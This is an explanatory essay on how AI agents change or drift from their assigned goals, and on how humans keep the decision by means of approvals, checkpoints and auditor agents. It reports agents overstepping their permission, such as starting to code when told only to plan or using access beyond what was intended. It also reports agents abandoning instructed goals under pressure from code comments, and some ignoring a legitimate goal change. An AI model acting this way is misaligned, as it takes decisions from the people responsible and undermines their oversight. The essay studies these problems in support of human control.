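Even an agent that judges every surprising result correctly still needs permission to change the goal. When someone gives an agent a job, they let it use certain files, money and access for a particular purpose. Changing how it pursues that purpose stays within that permission. If an agent in the invoice case tests the currency code before the discount code, the company still gets what it asked for. But if the agent starts correcting invoices from March, it is using access it received for one job to do another, and the company will have to answer to its customers for the result. Correcting the invoices may well be right, but the company never agreed to it. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had interpreted routine instructions as giving them wider permission than anyone had intended.

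### How software can choose a new goal

Computer scientists were building software that changes its own goals well before language models could act as agents. Aha (2018), in *Goal Reasoning*, describes the field as the study of agents that can deliberate about their objectives and select them for themselves. An ordinary planner takes a situation and a goal and returns a plan. A goal reasoner also takes the current situation s and the current goal g and returns a goal g′, which may be the same one or a new one:

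β(s, g) → g′

A design called goal-driven autonomy does this in four steps. It comes from *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation* (Molineaux, Klenk and Aha, 2010). Aha describes a later version that controlled a small unmanned submarine. The submarine had to survey an area, as in a search for mines, while a simulated ship passed nearby.

1. **Detect a discrepancy.** The submarine compares its sonar readings with what its plan predicted. The plan did not predict engine noise or sonar pings.
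2. **Explain it.** Engine noise alone means that a ship is in range. Pings mean that the ship is hostile and searching for the submarine.
3. **Form a new goal.** A hostile ship calls for a retreat to a safe point. A neutral ship calls for no new goal.
4. **Manage the goals.** The submarine ranks the retreat above the survey and plans a route to the safe point. When the pings stop, it goes back to the survey.

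The submarine responded correctly in all 25 simulated trials and all six trials in Chesapeake Bay. But the researchers had already decided that it should retreat from a hostile ship and had written a rule for this, so it only had to recognise when the rule applied. In effect, it followed a conditional plan whose branches led to different goals, with no branch for a goal that nobody had thought of.

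Changing the goal can improve results. *Goal Reasoning as Multilevel Planning* (Paredes and Ruml, 2017) describes tests in a strategy game and a naval simulation, where an agent that could change its goal did better than one that kept replanning towards the original. In a game, the score shows whether the new goal was an improvement, but a company deciding whether to reopen three rounds of invoices has no such score.

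### Goals that change without anyone deciding

A goal reasoner changes its goal deliberately. In *goal drift*, an agent gradually departs from its assigned goal without anyone choosing a new one.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested for goal drift by having language models manage a fictional firm's investments. They instructed each model either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. They then used news articles and emails to press it towards the other goal, without ever ordering it to switch. The drift score measures how much less the model invests in line with its goal when it is under pressure. If it puts 80% of its money into shares that suit its goal without pressure and 60% under pressure, the score is 0.2.

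All four models drifted. When the instructions simply stated that the goal was profit, the scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. Adding that profit was the model's "one and only goal" reduced the drift considerably.

Another version of the test was closer to exploratory work. The agent had to pursue profit for a while so that it could cut emissions later, and then switch back. Most of the models did worse the longer they had pursued profit, which had partly become the goal in these runs. They were more likely to keep shares they should have sold than to buy the wrong new ones.

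Those models are now old, and *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found that newer ones resist the same pressure much better. Over 30 rounds, only GPT-4o-mini, one of the original four, drifted appreciably. The researchers then gave the newer models the record of a GPT-4o-mini agent that had already drifted and had them take over from it. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting. Some others seemed to recognise the correct goal but did not fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the experiments. This matters for long projects, where one agent may take over another's unfinished work.

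Menon and colleagues also tested whether agents would follow a legitimate change of goal. After the agents had pursued profit for 15 rounds, the researchers edited the original instructions to make cutting emissions the goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept to the old goal. The researchers sent no new message announcing the change, so these models may not have detected it. Someone who changes an agent's goal should probably tell the agent explicitly.

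*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) studied coding agents under pressure from comments in the code they were working on. Three agents each handled 12 requests in a row under an instruction that favoured one value over another. In one case, the instruction was to save time by relying on an earlier login check instead of checking again before sensitive operations, while comments in the code described this as unsafe. GPT-5 mini obeyed the instruction at first, but by the ninth request it was breaking it in all ten runs. When the instruction favoured security and the comments favoured speed, it mostly followed the instruction.

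An agent that obeys code comments over its instructions lets anyone who can edit the code change the goal. Many engineers would still sympathise with GPT-5 mini, since the comments described a real risk. If the agent had refused the request instead, Saebo and colleagues would not have counted a violation, and the person in charge would have had a chance to decide.

The newest evidence covers much longer runs. In *3D GameDev Arena*, Bai, Jian and colleagues (2026) had agents build browser games from written specifications, which typically took hours and around a thousand model calls. A language model then reviewed samples from each quarter of a run and judged whether each action still served the task, including any approved changes, and whether the action followed the original plan.

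| Agent | Actions that served the task, whole run | Actions that followed the plan, last quarter of large tasks |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-6.1 Sol** | 99.7% | 91.4% |
| **GPT-6 Astra** | 100% | 100% |
| **Kimi K3** | 96.1% | 98.6% |

Nearly all of GPT-6.1 Sol's departures from the plan still served the task, so they changed the means rather than the goal. Most of Kimi K3's lapses were about permission. It sometimes started coding when told only to plan, and excluding those cases raises its first figure to 99.3%. None of these runs pressured the agents to change goals, so the results show that they remember a goal well over a long run, but not how well they resist pressure to abandon it.

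According to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), testers still lack an agreed criterion for goal drift. Any criterion will need to allow for goals that ought to change. These experiments mostly reward an agent for keeping to its current instructions, so an agent that fixed tonight's totals and never mentioned the old invoices would get full marks.

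### Dividing the decision

One way to keep most of the speed of an autonomous agent is to let it change its methods freely, within limits a person has stated, while a person decides whether to change the goal. If the agent finds a reason to change the goal, it proposes the change, presents its evidence and waits for an answer. While it waits, it can continue the original job but not act on the new goal.

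*R-HTN* (2026), a paper on planning, distinguishes agents that simply carry out the user's task from agents that also check it against standing directives, such as a ban on entering a red zone. The second kind can check whether it is breaking a directive now or will break one in its next few steps. It can also look for a repaired plan that avoids the red zone and still achieves the user's goal. If it finds one, only the means have changed. If there isn't one, then under the divided arrangement a person decides whether to give up the directive or the goal.

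In the invoice case, the division might look like this:

| What the agent wants to do | Who decides | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Test the currency code after the discount code passes** | The agent | The goal is the same |
| **Make the program reject a second copy of a file** | The agent | It corrects the totals, as requested |
| **Count the invoices affected since March** | The agent | It only reads records, and a person will need the number |
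| **Delete the duplicate entries since March** | A person | The company may need them to work out refunds |
| **Correct the old invoices** | A person | It is a new goal, and it affects customers |

The proposal could be a short report that the duplicates began in March and affected three rounds of invoices, with the log entries and a list of customers attached. It would also set out the choices, such as refunds or taking the money off the next bill. It should go to someone who can make that decision. The programmer who assigned the job probably can't, so the instructions should name the billing manager or whoever else is responsible.

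The instructions should also state the job's purpose, as in "Correct tonight's totals so that customers pay what they owe". The purpose gives the agent a reason to report the old invoices, while the stated limits still prevent it from sending refunds by itself.

### Systems that pause or keep a record

Some research systems already work partly in this way. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the AI Scientist*, describe one that searches the literature and analyses data in repeated cycles. In its semi-autonomous mode, it decides after each cycle whether to continue or consult the user. It should pause if findings contradict each other, if the next steps lead in incompatible directions, or if the results suggest a direction the user may not want. The user can then approve the plan, change it or replace the research objective. An autonomous mode runs for up to 20 cycles by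 default without consulting the user.

These are sensible reasons to pause, and several apply even when no step has failed. But Weidener and colleagues benchmarked only the system's data-analysis component, which answered 48.8% of open questions in computational biology correctly. That score doesn't show whether the system pauses at the right moments.

*MatHarness* (Fei, Li and colleagues, 2026) recorded every human intervention in a materials science project. The system studied how surface molecules on a copper–zinc catalyst affect which metal comes to the surface. People could guide it only by sending a message or by approving or rejecting a proposal, so the record shows who made each decision. Over 13,679 tool calls, the system revised its plan six times and its goal twice, and people intervened 16 times.

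| Type of intervention | Number |
|---|---|
| **Setting the original task** | 1 |
| **Correcting a technical problem** | 3 |
| **Restricting the method** | 1 |
| **Steering the goal** | 2 |
| **Approving a choice between paths, or answering a request for help** | 9 |

That is about one intervention for every 855 tool calls, so people kept control of the direction without choosing most of the steps. The record also helps explain why the finished paper refers to a "companion study" that doesn't exist. One change of goal had split the project into two papers, and the system later merged them but left the phrase in.

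The case study can't show whether the two changes of goal were good, or whether the system would have made them by itself. Fei and colleagues ran the project once and did not compare it with other research agents or with a version that had no human guidance.

Other systems ask for approval at fixed stages. *NORA* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent for research with geographical data that needs a person to approve the research idea, the account of the findings and the final submission. It also asks before using sensitive data sources. The person therefore sees any change of goal eventually, but if an early experiment undermines the idea, the agent may finish the experiments and several rounds of internal review before anyone has to approve the findings.

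Venkatesan, Wen and colleagues (2026) warn in *PLOVER* that agents operating a computer screen may silently reinterpret what the user wants. Their system displays each revision of the plan so the user can correct the remaining steps without losing finished work. Working alone, the agent failed to complete 26 of 38 difficult tasks. When it retried those 26 with a person's help, it completed 17 fully and six partly, with about two interventions per task. Some might have succeeded on a second try without help, but the researchers did not report such a run. The interventions mostly returned the agent to the goal the user already had. A visible plan should make it easier to spot a change of goal, but this test did not measure that.

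### Where do means end and goals begin?

The arrangement depends on distinguishing a change of goal from a change of means, and the difference is often unclear. Paredes and Ruml argue that goal reasoning is simply planning at several levels, where an action at one level is a goal at the next. For a relief team, "rescue survivors" is one action in a larger plan, but it is the goal for whoever plans the search.

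They support this with a small simulation in which a vehicle collects food. The vehicle is heading for food at one location when it finds some closer to home, so it takes that back instead. An ordinary planner produced this apparent change of goal just by maximising total reward. *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle* (2026) also uses a single planning method to form goals and to revise them after surprises. So an agent's workings may contain no marker for the point where a person ought to take over.

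People can decide which changes need approval by looking at what each change would do. A sensible rule would require approval if a change affects people outside the job, spends more than an agreed sum, can't be undone, or alters what counts as finished. Under that rule, reissuing an invoice needs approval whether someone calls it a goal or a step. Companies already limit their employees this way. A clerk, for example, may be allowed to refund $50 but not $5,000.

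Any such list will have gaps, and an agent can change the goal through many small steps that each look harmless. In the test of open-ended research described earlier, two agents responded to criticism by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Each edit made the paper more accurate, but together they turned an ambitious question into a much smaller one. To catch this, someone has to compare the current work with the original request now and then, even if no single change has needed approval.

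### What if the agent does not report the problem?

A person can't decide on a change of goal if the agent never raises it. The biology tests in the previous section give some reason to worry, because most of the agents that kept the expected answer despite contrary evidence never mentioned a conflict. Bisht and colleagues cite a study of simulated discovery in which language models could extend known results but consistently missed the anomalies that should have made them abandon a hypothesis.

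Asking an agent what its goal is may help a little. Arike and colleagues asked each model to state its goal at the end of their simulations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which drifted least, never named the wrong goal, while GPT-4o mini, which drifted most, usually did. But Menon and colleagues found that some newer models seemed to identify the correct goal and still failed to act on it, so a correct answer is only weak evidence that an agent is following its goal.

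A better check is to have something other than the agent review the work. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes a second agent that watches the first and steps in when it drifts. According to the paper, drift is harder to catch than errors or repeated actions because it builds up from steps that each seem plausible. Fei and colleagues' system has such an auditor. The system had drafted a paper claiming that the shape of the catalyst's surface reversed the effect of one molecule. The auditor noticed that the two surfaces also differed in how densely the molecule covered them, and further calculations showed that the claim was wrong.

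An auditor built on a similar model may miss the same things as the agent, and it won't recognize why the old invoices matter if nobody has told it what the totals are for. That is a good reason to keep a few fixed checkpoints where a person reads the main results whether or not the agent has reported a problem, as in Zhou and colleagues' system.

### The case for letting the agent decide

Aha writes that goal reasoning is useful when the operator isn't always available. An underwater vehicle, for example, can be out of contact for weeks. In simulated air combat, an agent that changed its own goals beat an expert-written program by 165 wins to 5. It might have lost many of those fights if it had needed a pilot's approval for every change of target.

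That result supports delegating some goals in advance. People had chosen the combat agent's priorities, such as its own safety and disrupting the enemy, and a human pilot could overrule it at any time. A company can likewise authorize a billing agent to hold back tonight's invoices if it finds a serious fault and can't reach anyone. Holding them back changes the goal temporarily, but it is safe and reversible, and it gives people time to make the larger decision.

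For work that isn't an emergency, the case for waiting depends on three quantities. Let q be the chance that the person would reject the agent's new goal, H the harm from pursuing it wrongly, and D the cost of the delay. Waiting is worthwhile if

qH > D

Suppose sending customers the wrong corrections would cost $50,000 and a day's delay costs $500. The agent should then wait if there is more than a 1% chance that the manager would choose differently. When the harm is small and easy to undo, such as when an agent analyses an extra data set, it may be better to go ahead and tell the person afterwards.

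The delay also depends on how often the agent asks. If a person reads messages only during office hours, an agent that finishes at a random time waits about 15 hours on average, as calculated earlier. Fei and colleagues say their project took about two weeks. Two such waits, one for each change of goal, would take up about 9% of that time if all other work stopped. Adding waits for the nine approvals and requests for help would raise the share to about half. Asking only about changes of goal would therefore cause much less delay than asking at every fork.

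A system can also learn from earlier answers. *Human-Centric Goal Reasoning with Ripple-Down Rules* (2024) describes a system for simulated search and rescue that lets a human trainer suggest a different goal, then updates its rules to make the same choice in similar situations. This saves time, but someone should check what the system counts as similar. A manager who approves automatic refunds for a duplicated file might not want them when the customer is already disputing the bill.

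Another argument for delegation is that people get attached to their first ideas, like some students in Dunbar's genetics experiment and the scientists who resisted Shechtman's discovery. A person with the final say could reject a good proposal to avoid admitting that months of work had gone in the wrong direction.

Agents may not be any better in this. Bisht and colleagues think a model trained on the published literature would probably have discarded Shechtman's result because it contradicted that literature. They also asked 12 leading models for hypotheses in two areas of science and got very similar ideas from all of them. Two of the models in Menon and colleagues' test kept pursuing their first goal after people had replaced it.

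Bisht and colleagues also argue that choosing a problem takes a different kind of judgement from solving one, because it means weighing what a field needs against what is practical. They cite an analysis of 41.3 million papers in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others, while the range of topics studied shrank by nearly 5%. The figures describe topics chosen by people, so they don't show what an agent would choose. But an agent free to change its goal might similarly favour questions with plenty of data and a clear score.

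A company can reduce the effect of attachment to the first plan without handing over the decision. A colleague with no stake in that plan can read the same evidence and rule on the proposal, instead of the person who set the original question. Requiring a written reason for any refusal would also make it harder to dismiss an unwelcome result.
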